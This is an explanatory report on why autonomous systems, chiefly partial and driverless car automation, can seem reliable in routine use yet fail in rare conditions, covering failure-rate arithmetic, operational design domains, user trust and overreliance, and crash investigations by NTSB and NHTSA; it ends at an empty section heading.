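# Autonomous systems that work in routine use and fail in rare conditions

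## What does it mean to be reliable in routine use but not in rare conditions?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task over time without a person directing each step, such as an aircraft autopilot, a car that steers itself or a program that works through a job on a computer. Some of these systems work so well in ordinary conditions that people stop checking them, but the systems then fail when conditions become unusual.

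On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E driving hands-free on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, was traveling at 74.7 mph when it hit a Honda stopped in its lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford recorded no braking or steering by its driver or its own systems before the impact.

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how a Ford using partial automation hit a stationary Honda at highway speed in the dark. Moments earlier, another driver had come up behind the Honda and changed lanes around it. The investigators concluded that the Ford's driver, distracted by the infotainment screen, relied too much on the automation and failed to monitor it. They also judged that the Ford's collision avoidance systems likely could not handle a stationary car in those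 conditions. The Honda's driver had been drinking, which may have contributed. The crash required both a situation the Ford did not handle and a driver who was no longer watching for one.

Ford's hands-free mode, BlueCruise, and Tesla's driver-assistance systems are forms of partial automation, which steers and controls speed while a human driver must supervise throughout. A driverless vehicle, such as a robotaxi, has no human driver responsible for supervising it.

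### Failure rates and the conditions behind them

A failure here means any time the system does not do its job acceptably, whether or not a part broke. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use, which may be a trip, a mile or an hour. For an AI agent, which is a language-model system that takes many actions with software tools to complete a task, the unit is one task.

The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure could cause. Course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology reproduce targets from John Musa, a pioneer of software reliability engineering. Where a failure could kill hundreds of people, the target is one failure per billion hours of operation, or one in about 114,000 years. Where it might kill one or two, the target is one per million hours. Where it would cause about $1,000 in damage, the target is one every six weeks.

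These figures mean little until someone has specified the conditions of use. Briand (2010), in lecture slides on the same subject, notes that the definition of reliability assumes a specified environment, so a test supports a claim about the field only if the test conditions resemble the field. Engineers call this specification an operational profile. It describes the mix of conditions a system meets in use and how often each occurs. Musa's version listed a program's operations and their probabilities. A profile for a car should also include the weather, the light, the road layout and the behaviour of other road users.

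A rare condition is one that makes up a very small share of the operational profile, regardless of how difficult it is for the system. A hot-air balloon drifting over the road, for example, is rare but gives a car no trouble. A difficult condition that is common will soon show up in the statistics. The conditions that cause concern are both rare and badly handled. Rarity also depends on whose profile is used, since snow may be rare in one city and lie for months in another.

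The overall failure rate is an average over the profile, with each condition weighted by how often it occurs:

P(failure) = sum over all conditions of P(condition) × P(failure given that condition)

Take an invented car service with round numbers. On 99.9% of trips it meets ordinary conditions and fails once in a million. On the other 0.1% it meets rare conditions and fails once in a hundred. The sum is then

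P(failure) = (0.999 × 0.000001) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011

or about 1.1 failures in 100,000 trips. The make-up of that figure is easier to see over 100 million trips:

| Conditions | Trips | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,900,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 100 |
| Rare | 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| All | 100,000,000 | about 1.1 in 100,000 | about 1,100 |

About 91% of the failures occur in 0.1% of the use, which the average failure rate does not show. Another service could have the same overall rate by failing 1.1 times in 100,000 trips in every condition. In rare conditions, its trips would be about 900 times less likely to fail.

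If engineers cut the car's failure rate in ordinary conditions by a factor of ten, the overall rate falls by only about 8%, even though the car spends nearly all its time in those conditions. Halving the failure rate in rare conditions lowers the overall rate by about 45%. The overall rate also depends on where the car drives. In a city where those rare conditions make up 1% of trips, the same car with the same software would fail about once in 10,000 trips, roughly nine times as often as before. A failure rate measured in one place therefore applies in another only if the mix of conditions is the same.

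The obvious remedy is to split the data by condition, and some assessors split it finely. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) use "operational slices". One slice covers a city junction with traffic signals, in dry daytime conditions, at 10 to 15 metres per second, on one version of the software. Changing only the speed band makes a different slice. Their example is a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes. In a hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions within one slice, the monitor makes four errors: two needless interventions and two missed ones.

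A count of failures doesn't distinguish a needless intervention from a missed hazard. Salako and Muhammad prove bounds on how much confidence such data can support, and find that an assessor who knows that four failures occurred, but not their types, can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions while trying to be cautious. Their result is mathematical and concerns missing failure types, not missing conditions, but it suggests that reading pooled data cautiously may not make up for the detail lost in pooling.

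### Trust, and what a user has to go on

Trust is the belief that a system will do its job, and reliance is acting as though it will, for example by not checking it. A person can have one without the other. A nervous passenger may rely on a car because no other is available, and a driver who trusts the automation may still watch the road.

Drawing on a long line of research, *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers should aim for calibrated trust rather than as much trust as possible. Too much trust leads people to misuse a technology, and too little leads them to avoid a useful one. In its surveys on face recognition and biometric payment, the paper treats the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust, a reading that follows from its idea of calibration. The respondents had only watched short videos about the technology,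 so no one compared their trust with how well a system performed for them.

For a system with rare failures, one trust score per person is too coarse, because calibrated trust has to match what the system can do in the conditions at hand. Suppose a user of the invented car service knows its exact overall failure rate and expects that rate on every trip. On ordinary trips, this estimate is too high by a factor of about eleven, which does little harm. On rare trips, where the error matters, it is too low by a factor of about 900.

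Users need to know which conditions a system can handle. A system's coverage is the set of conditions it handles acceptably, whether or not anyone has written them down. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its developers state that it is designed to work. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a reference vocabulary from an engineering association, gives the example of a feature designed only for access-controlled freeways, in low-speed traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. All of these conditions must hold at once.

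An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, but the system may also work outside those conditions or fail within them. SAE International notes that manufacturers may set the limits for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management, in which case the system might work perfectly well outside them. The dangerous case is a condition inside the ODD that the system can't handle, which no document lists until somebody has found it.

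### Broken parts, gaps and use outside the ODD

People use the term "system failure" for at least three kinds of event, which differ in how much warning a user could have had.

A random fault is a breakdown that can happen in any conditions, such as a dead camera, a failed computing module or a burst tyre. SAE International uses the term "system failure" only for malfunctions of this sort, and excludes lapses caused by the inherent design limits of a driver-support feature. By that definition, a partial automation system that drives into a stopped car may not have failed, because recognising the car was the driver's job. The distinction helps engineers but does little for people on the road, so this report uses the broader definition of failure given earlier.

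A gap inside the ODD is a condition that the developer's statement includes but the system handles badly, even when every part is working. Salako and Muhammad explain that the car industry has one standard, ISO 26262, for hazards from malfunctioning electronics and another, ISO 21448, for "functional insufficiencies", where the design itself is inadequate for the situation. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, by Hogan, describes Waymo's driverless taxis as very adept in normal road conditions, but they have needed recalls over closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections.

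In the remaining case, the system keeps running after conditions have moved outside the ODD. Whether this can happen depends heavily on the type of automation. In SAE International's scheme, a feature that performs the whole driving task within a limited ODD also monitors those limits and prevents operation beyond them. Partial automation is not expected to do this, and the driver decides when to switch it on and off. Eight days after the San Antonio crash, another Mach-E in hands-free mode went through a Philadelphia work zone at 72.4 mph, where the limit was 45, and hit two stationary cars, killing both of their drivers. The NTSB found that the Mach-E's driver was impaired and probably using her phone. Whether or not Ford's ODD excluded these conditions, neither the work zone nor its speed limit had ended the hands-free driving.

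Users could in principle foresee the failures outside the ODD, provided that the developer has published the limits in usable form and users can tell when conditions cross them. Heavy rain is easy to see, but it is harder to notice when the angle of the sun or the state of the lane paint crosses a limit. Nobody can foresee the moment of a random fault, though if these faults really do occur regardless of conditions, routine use gives a fair sample of how often they happen. Neither the published limits nor routine use helps users foresee failures from a gap inside the ODD, because the conditions are within the limits and seldom or never arise in routine use. Unless the developer has found the gap and disclosed it, users have no reason to expect trouble, and the developer may not know about the gap either.

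The San Antonio crash is hard to classify. The NTSB's finding points to a design limit rather than a broken part. But an operational design domain (ODD) defined by roads, weather and light may not mention a car parked in a live lane, in which case it is unclear whether the crash happened inside or outside the ODD. The number of failures that count as gaps therefore depends partly on how detailed the developer made the ODD.

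### Supervisors, passengers and fleet operators

The consequences of a failure also depend on who can respond. The supervisor, such as a driver using partial automation, must watch the system, correct its errors and handle what it does not attempt. The system's design determines this role, regardless of what the person is actually doing. In SAE International's terms, a driver who neglects to monitor the road still has the role of driver. A takeover is the transfer of control from the system to a person during operation, which happens when the supervisor steps in.

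With what SAE International calls conditional automation, the person in the driver's seat need not keep watch but must take over promptly when the car issues an alert. The standard compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which a person can do without monitoring it. The arrangement works only if the car issues the alert. In a silent failure, which the system neither detects nor announces, the person may have nothing to respond to.

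A passenger or customer does not operate the system and may be unable to intervene. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, sorts trips by what the person on board must do, from driving the whole way to trips on which driving is neither necessary nor permitted. On trips where driving is not permitted, the passenger's only decision is whether to get in. Calibrated trust still matters to passengers, but they have to act on it before the trip, when they know least about the conditions ahead.

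Remote operators and the company that runs the fleet support a driverless vehicle, but remote assistance is limited. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to go on. The car does all the driving, and in this example it also had to detect the problem first.

Remote help can also run short. In December 2025 a substation fire cut power to much of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead signal as an all-way stop, but many stopped in the road and did not move on, and the remote staff could not keep up with the number of cases. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that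 day, and people had to clear about 60 of them from the streets by hand. The failure-rate formula covers one trip at a time, so it does not account for the possibility that a rare condition will affect a whole fleet in the same hour.

The company's one great advantage over its customers is the number of trips it observes. GSMinfo reports that Waymo provides about 500,000 paid rides a week. At the invented failure rates used above, a fleet of that size would meet rare conditions on 500 trips a week and fail on five or six trips a week in total. A customer who rode twice a day would see one failure about every 125 years on average.

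## How does a good record lead people to rely on a system?

The invented car service fails on about 1.1 in 100,000 trips, so a customer who has made 1,000 trips has a 99% chance of never having seen a failure. If 100,000 customers have each made 1,000 trips, together they have seen about 1,100 failures, but nearly 99,000 of them have seen none and can judge the car only by a spotless record. About 90% of customers would still have seen no failures if the car were ten times worse in rare conditions.

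### Trust that people learn and trust that they bring

In a 1987 paper that Beltrão and colleagues summarise, Muir treated trust in a machine as an expectation that its users keep updating. She argued that designers could help by making a system's trustworthiness easier to perceive and by correcting any parts of a user's trust that were poorly calibrated.

Muir and Moray tested a fuller version of the theory in 1996, with operators running a simulated process plant. They expected operators to find the automation predictable at first, then dependable, and finally to have something like faith in it. According to *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, a later re-examination of their model, the results suggested the opposite order. Apart from a few notable exceptions, the operators' trust also changed very little with experience. If that holds more widely, a good record may protect trust more than it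 creates it, because users start with faith in the machine and months of smooth running give them no reason to revise it.

Lee and See (2004) write in *Trust in Automation* that trust depends on history, including other people's reports and even gossip. For the car service, gossip adds little, because about 99 in 100 of the experienced customers a newcomer might ask have never seen a failure either.

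Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds: what the system has done, how it works, and why its designers built it. Routine use tells people a lot about what the system has done but very little about how it works or why it was built. Users can infer the rest. After months of good lane-keeping, for instance, a driver may conclude that the car's methods must suit the road. Lee and See note that trust can be volatile when it rests on only one kind of information.

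Parasuraman and Riley set out the usual terms for inappropriate reliance in 1997. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a job without due regard for how people will then perform. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. They also describe paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

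### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms for how well trust fits a system.

Calibration, as before, is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do.

Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A user whose trust has poor resolution trusts a mediocre system almost as much as an excellent one.

Specificity is how closely a person's trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular situation. With functional specificity, a driver might trust a car's steering more than its braking for stopped vehicles. With temporal specificity, trust rises and falls as the system's capability changes, including changes caused by a new context.

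Trust that someone carries from ordinary conditions into rare ones lacks temporal specificity. The customer may be well calibrated on average, correctly expecting a failure about once in 90,000 trips. She may also have good resolution, trusting this service more than a less reliable rival. But suppose that snow is one of the rare conditions. She trusts the car as much in the first snow of winter as she did the day before, although it is now far more likely to fail. Her lack of specificity makes her badly calibrated for that trip. If the problem were poor resolution instead, she would notice the snow but lower her trust only slightly.

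A trusting disposition seems to be separate from the reliance that a good record produces. Lee and See cite a laboratory study in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of automation failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. One explanation they offer is that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the situation, though they say this needs further investigation.

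### Is the customer irrational?

Her 1,000 clean trips are good evidence of how the car performs in ordinary conditions. If it failed on one ordinary trip in a hundred, the chance of a record like hers would be about 1 in 23,000, so she can safely dismiss a failure rate that high.

A person's own trips are very poor evidence about rare conditions. If these conditions occur on one trip in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 trips has a 37% chance of never meeting them. A car that fails on one in a hundred of its trips in rare conditions would give her a clean record about 99% of the time, and a worse car that fails on one in ten would still do so about 90% of the time. A clean record is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely with the better car, so it should barely change her opinion about which of the two she is riding in.

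So her trust is reasonable as long as the next trip comes from the same mix of conditions as the last thousand, because the car will probably keep doing well in conditions like those. She cannot infer that it will do well in conditions missing from her record, and she makes that mistake if she keeps the same expectation when winter comes or she moves to another city. To avoid it, she has to notice that the conditions have changed and know that the change affects how well the car drives.

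### Decisions from experience

Psychologists have studied a simplified version of her problem. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev gave 100 students six choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the payoffs and their probabilities. The other half pressed two unlabelled buttons on a screen as often as they liked, seeing one outcome each time, before making a single choice that counted.

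In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, losing 3.2 points on average. Among students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had sampled the outcomes. Across the six problems, the students who sampled chose as though rare outcomes mattered less than their probabilities warranted.

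Many of the students had seen the rare outcomes seldom or never. A typical student pressed the two buttons about 15 times in total, or seven or eight times each. The gamble had a 10% chance of producing the large loss on each press, so a student who pressed it seven times had about a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing that loss.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from Experience" = Sampling Error + Prospect Theory*, argued that this sampling error accounts for nearly all of the difference. They put the frequencies each student had actually seen into prospect theory, a standard model of choice in which people give small probabilities too much weight. The model predicted the choices well without assuming that people underweight the rare events they have experienced.

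Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) later pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. They agreed that small samples were the largest cause of the gap. But some gap remained even when sampling error was close to zero, so Fox and Hadar's explanation is probably incomplete. People may also give recent outcomes extra weight, or treat a probability they have experienced differently from one they have read.

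This dispute hardly matters for a car that fails once in about 90,000 trips, because sampling error alone means that 99 customers in 100 have never seen a failure. The unexplained part matters more for systems that fail often enough for most users to have seen it happen. The students in the experiments also had an easier task than drivers do, because the odds behind each button never changed.

### A month with partial automation

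The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab published two field studies in September 2024. In both, volunteers drove a car with partial automation for about a month while cameras recorded them.

For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 drivers in the Boston area. The car's partial automation, Pilot Assist, requires the driver to keep at least one hand on the wheel. Analysts checked the highway footage for "visual-manual" activities, such as eating, grooming or handling a phone. The researchers split the drivers into three groups because Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the project. The percentages below are each group's share of driving time spent on these activities.

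| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Hours on Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours on Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

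The results for Groups A and B fit the idea that people relax as a good record builds up. At first, both groups were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the end they were more distracted with it. Group C was distracted from the start, for about a third of the time it used Pilot Assist.

The evidence is thin, though. Group B's figure for weeks 3 and 4 comes from about 36 minutes of Pilot Assist driving by ten people. The rise in the group's odds of distraction was statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 15.8 times. Group A's rise was not significant. Both groups also used Pilot Assist less in the second half of the month, so some of the increase may reflect which drivers kept using it rather than changes in individual drivers' behavior.

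IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) is an earlier analysis of the ten Volvo drivers who make up group A, so its result is not independent. It reported the same pattern, and after correcting errors in the video coding, IIHS estimated that the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month.

Group C differed from the other groups in too many ways to tell why its drivers were more distracted. It had the newest software, the researchers had recruited people who did a lot of highway driving, and the training emphasised the benefits of the automation. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, the journal version of the study, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that heavy exposure to roads where the system performs well may have contributed. The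 hours in the table are consistent with this. In the first two weeks, drivers in group C averaged two hours on Pilot Assist, while those in the other groups averaged 10 to 15 minutes. Group C may have got used to the system within days, too early for a comparison of two-week periods to show the change.

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The car's Autopilot system monitored attention mainly with a sensor that detected small turns of the steering wheel. If it detected none for some time, the car displayed a silent warning. If the driver still did not respond, the car added sounds, and eventually slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

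The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, warnings that stopped at the silent stage rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while warnings that went further fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. Over the same period, the share of time around the silent warnings that drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points. They also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a warning ended.

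These drivers quickly learned how long they could ignore the road before the car warned them. A warning every three miles gave them frequent feedback about the steering sensor. A month of driving gives far less feedback about how Autopilot handles a hazard such as a car parked across the lane at night.

The effect on safety is unclear. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) notes that long lapses of attention are more dangerous than short ones, but if short lapses become frequent enough, the attention between them is of little use. Mueller and colleagues studied only the warnings and the ten seconds on either side, so they could not say how attentive the drivers were over whole trips. The driver had a hand on the wheel at about half of the warnings, so a warning does not prove inattention. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The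 participants were getting used to an unfamiliar car, and nobody knows whether their habits had settled by the fourth week.

Both studies recorded what drivers did but did not measure crash risk. Growing trust is one explanation for the drivers' behavior, along with boredom and familiarity with the controls.

### Experience without feedback

Using a system may not be enough to teach people how far to trust it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 418 people in the UK each looked at 15 images of skin lesions, along with an AI system's estimate of whether each lesion was melanoma, and rated how far they trusted each estimate. The researchers compared these ratings with the system's real performance and found no evidence that participants' trust became better calibrated with experience.

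The trial had only fifteen cases, and the participants never learned which estimates were correct, so they had little to learn from. This is a weakness for studying whether feedback calibrates trust, but it makes the experiment a fair model of silent failures, because a user who has not noticed several failures still believes the system has a clean record.

In the study by Ventura and colleagues, the set of cases that a participant happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was from case to case. The information they received beforehand added about 3%. The researchers take this as a sign that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. Some of the 31% may be an artefact, because the set of cases also determined the performance score against which each person's trust was judged. It would therefore explain some variation even if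 everyone gave identical ratings. The set of cases explained only 6.4% of the variation in the raw trust ratings.

### After the first visible failure

About one in 90 of the car service's customers sees a failure within 1,000 trips. A customer who sees one and judges by her own record will put the failure rate at one in 1,000, about 90 times the true rate. The other customers, judging the same way, will put it at zero, so nobody's personal record of 1,000 trips can match the true rate.

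People react strongly to visible mistakes. In Muir and Moray's experiments, any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced operators' trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function also spread to another function of the same component, but not to separate components. The operators showed poor functional specificity, this time by trusting too little.

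People can regain trust in a system after losing it. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, measured trust repeatedly while people rode in a simulated automated car. Trust grew over the first part of the drive, dropped after a malfunction or a request to take over, and recovered as the drive continued without further trouble.

Whether that recovery makes sense depends on why the system failed. Later trips provide evidence about how often random faults happen, such as a dead camera, but a hundred trips on dry roads provide no evidence about how the car handles snow. The customer regains her trust during those dry trips, so by the next snowfall she may trust the car as much as she did before the failure, even if nobody has fixed it. With better temporal specificity, she would stay wary of the car in snow and trust it the rest of the time.

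Trusting a system too little also has drawbacks. A customer who leaves the service after one failure and drives herself is safer only if she fails fewer than 1.1 times per 100,000 trips. Some of the Volvo drivers may have made a similar choice. Reagan and colleagues describe some drivers in the earlier analysis who tried the automation cautiously and then decided not to use it.

Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and false alarms are hard to avoid when a hazard is rare. Suppose a car warns its driver of a hazard that occurs on one trip in 10,000. The warning never misses the hazard, but it also goes off on 1% of trips without it. Over 10,000 trips, the driver gets one true warning and about 100 false ones. If she starts to ignore the warnings or switches them off, almost every trip will seem to confirm her decision, but the warning won't protect her on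 the one trip where the hazard is real.

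## Why do users expect a system to handle more than it can?

After a year of using partial automation, a driver knows only some of what it can handle. She still has to guess what to expect from the car in situations where she has never tried it, such as a dust cloud or a closed lane. She will base her guess on what human drivers can do, what the car has let her do so far and what its maker has told her, all of which can lead her to expect more than the car can do.

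### Judging a machine by human standards

A person's skill in one driving situation is a fair guide to their skill in another. Somebody who merges smoothly onto a busy freeway will almost certainly recognise a parked fire engine too, because both tasks draw on eyesight and a general understanding of the world that they had before they drove. Driving tests rely on this, so an examiner can pass a learner after a short drive on a dry afternoon, and the licence also covers driving in snow, in darkness and at accident scenes.

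In software, being good at one task doesn't imply being good at a related one. A system can hold its lane for hours and still fail to react to a stopped car, as the Ford in San Antonio did. A driver may expect a system that keeps its lane well to detect hazards well too, because the two abilities have gone together in every human driver she has known.

Designers also use the human comparison. Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, and Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes chief executive Elon Musk's reasoning that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial networks should be enough. This doesn't show that the cameras and software in a particular car match a person's eyes and brain in low sun, though it may be right about what cameras could one day do. A human driver who is dazzled also knows it and can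 slow down.

### Limits that a driver cannot check

A published operational design domain (ODD) should correct users' guesses about what a system can handle, but it is hard to apply while driving. Tesla's more capable form of partial automation, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, steers, controls speed, changes lanes and responds to traffic signals. In September 2026 Tesla added a feature that can steer, brake or accelerate around a hazard when braking alone may not prevent a frontal collision.

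Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026) lists the conditions the feature needs to work. The car must have the newer of two generations of computer, a paid FSD plan, and both FSD and automatic emergency braking enabled. For frontal collisions, it must also be on a highway, below 85 mph, with no pedestrians, cyclists or slippery road surface detected. An owner can check the computer and settings at home, but in the second before a crash she can't tell whether the software has classed the road as slippery. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, shared an owner's video of the feature with the words "A guardian angel always looking out for you", which are much easier to remember than the conditions.

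When a system keeps running outside its operational design domain (ODD), the driver also takes this as evidence that it can handle the conditions. Suppose a car completes 99 out of 100 trips in heavy rain without failing, although its developer advises against using the system then. A driver who ignores the advice once has a 99% chance of a trip without failure, which would lead her to think the advice was overcautious. The next time it rains heavily, both that trip and the fact that the system still runs give her reason to discount the manual's warning.

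Outsiders may not be able to learn the limits from crashes either. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two Teslas that stopped on freeways in October 2025 and were struck from behind. In its reports to the regulator, Tesla redacted as confidential business information the crash narrative, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Without those fields, outsiders can't tell whether the system fell short within that area or was used outside it.

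### Updates that change the coverage

Drivers who have learned what their car can do may have to relearn it after a software update. Tesla began sending out version 15 of FSD in November 2026. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the update changed how the car detects debris and small animals and how it sets its speed in bad weather. It also made attention monitoring less strict in the faster driving profiles. What an owner had learned from version 14 about how the car behaves in rain, or how long she can look away before it warns her, may no longer be accurate.

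The notes describe the handling of bad weather as "improved" but don't specify how much rain is too much. Tesla also claimed a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, but *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) points out that the company did not define a critical intervention or say what it was comparing. Phil Duan, a self-driving lead at Tesla, wrote that the improvement takes millions of miles to become visible and will seldom show in one trip. He is probably right, and an owner would have just as much trouble noticing an update that made the car 25 times worse.

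Different versions of a system can also share a name. Teslas with the older computer run a cut-down version of FSD, so an owner who watches a video of another Tesla may see it do things her own can't.

### Names and advertising

IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) provides the clearest survey evidence that regular users overestimate these systems. Researchers surveyed about 600 owners who routinely used partial automation, roughly 200 for each of three systems. Among them, 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their vehicles as fully self-driving, although none of the three systems could replace a driver.

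With samples of that size, chance alone could move the two larger figures by about seven percentage points either way. The difference between ProPILOT Assist and the others is far too big to be due to chance, but the difference between Super Cruise and Autopilot is less certain. The question also measured comfort, which is not quite the same as a belief about what the system can handle. A driver might know that her car can miss a stopped truck and be comfortable with the risk.

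Other answers do suggest that owners misunderstood the systems. Super Cruise users were the most likely to say that an activity they considered unsafe with the system off became safe with it on. About 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said their system had switched off and would not restart, but some had confused a temporary suspension with a lockout for inattention. Many drivers in the survey had also needed to take over suddenly when the automation did something unexpected, so some remained overconfident even after seeing a failure.

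IIHS suggested that design and marketing contributed to the differences. Television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song, and the name Autopilot recalls the systems that fly airliners. But the owners and the systems also differed. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, and men were the majority of Super Cruise and Autopilot owners but not of ProPILOT Assist owners. Only Super Cruise allowed long periods with no hands on the wheel. A survey of existing owners can't separate the effect of a name from the effect of the car or of the kind of person who buys it.

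An earlier IIHS survey, from 2019, came closer to isolating the effect of the names. More than 2,000 drivers were given the names of partial automation systems without the makes of car or any description. For Autopilot, 48% said it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than 33% for any other name, including Super Cruise, the one system that did allow hands-free driving. The word "Autopilot" alone therefore led people to the wrong conclusion. The name Super Cruise did not have that effect, which makes it more likely that hands-free operation and the commercials account for its owners' answers in 2022.

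In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive, but gave Tesla time to make changes before any suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla had by then added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving", and it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. In February 2026 the department said it would not suspend the licence.

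In the European Union, Tesla sells FSD as "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). If the software is similar enough, a survey of European and American owners could show how much a cautious name changes what people expect after months of use. Names probably matter most to new owners, who have little else to judge the system by.

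### Autopilot and drivers who did not respond

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, investigated Autopilot from August 2021 to April 2024. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes. NHTSA excluded 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The other 467 fell into three groups.

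| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The Tesla hit something in its path, with time for an attentive driver to respond | 211 |
| The Tesla left the road in low traction, such as on a wet surface | 145 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off the automatic steering | 111 |

Each group fits a different mistake about the car. A driver may have assumed that it would see an obstacle, that it could cope with a wet road, or that it was still steering. Even a driver who knew exactly what Autopilot could handle could make the last mistake, because it is about which functions are on. Turning the wheel hard enough switched off the steering but left the speed control running. In a closer study of 55 such crashes, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

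NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) has more detail on the collisions with something in the car's path, which killed 14 people. For 109 of these collisions, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 where it was at least ten. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators looked at what drivers did, the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before impact.

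These drivers showed the signs of engagement that Tesla's monitoring checked for, but they still did not respond to hazards in plain view. NHTSA also found that Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched its own steering off when a driver adjusted the wheel. A driver who wanted to stay involved had to give up the assistance each time. The competing systems NHTSA tested let drivers steer and then resumed automatically.

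NHTSA concluded that weak controls on a permissive system had produced a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what Autopilot could do. The evidence for the weak controls is strong, but the evidence about expectations is less direct because investigators inferred them from crashes, comparisons with other cars and expert judgment. A driver who knew Autopilot's limits but was looking at her phone would have left the same record as one who thought the car could detect every hazard. Crash files also leave out drivers who noticed the hazard and braked in time, so they can't show how common either kind of driver is.

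Tesla accepted part of the finding. In December 2023 it recalled all its models with Autopilot, about two million vehicles in the US, and said the controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that, according to Teslarati, made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used the steering function away from controlled-access highways, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and notes that part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it.

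### When the warning does not come

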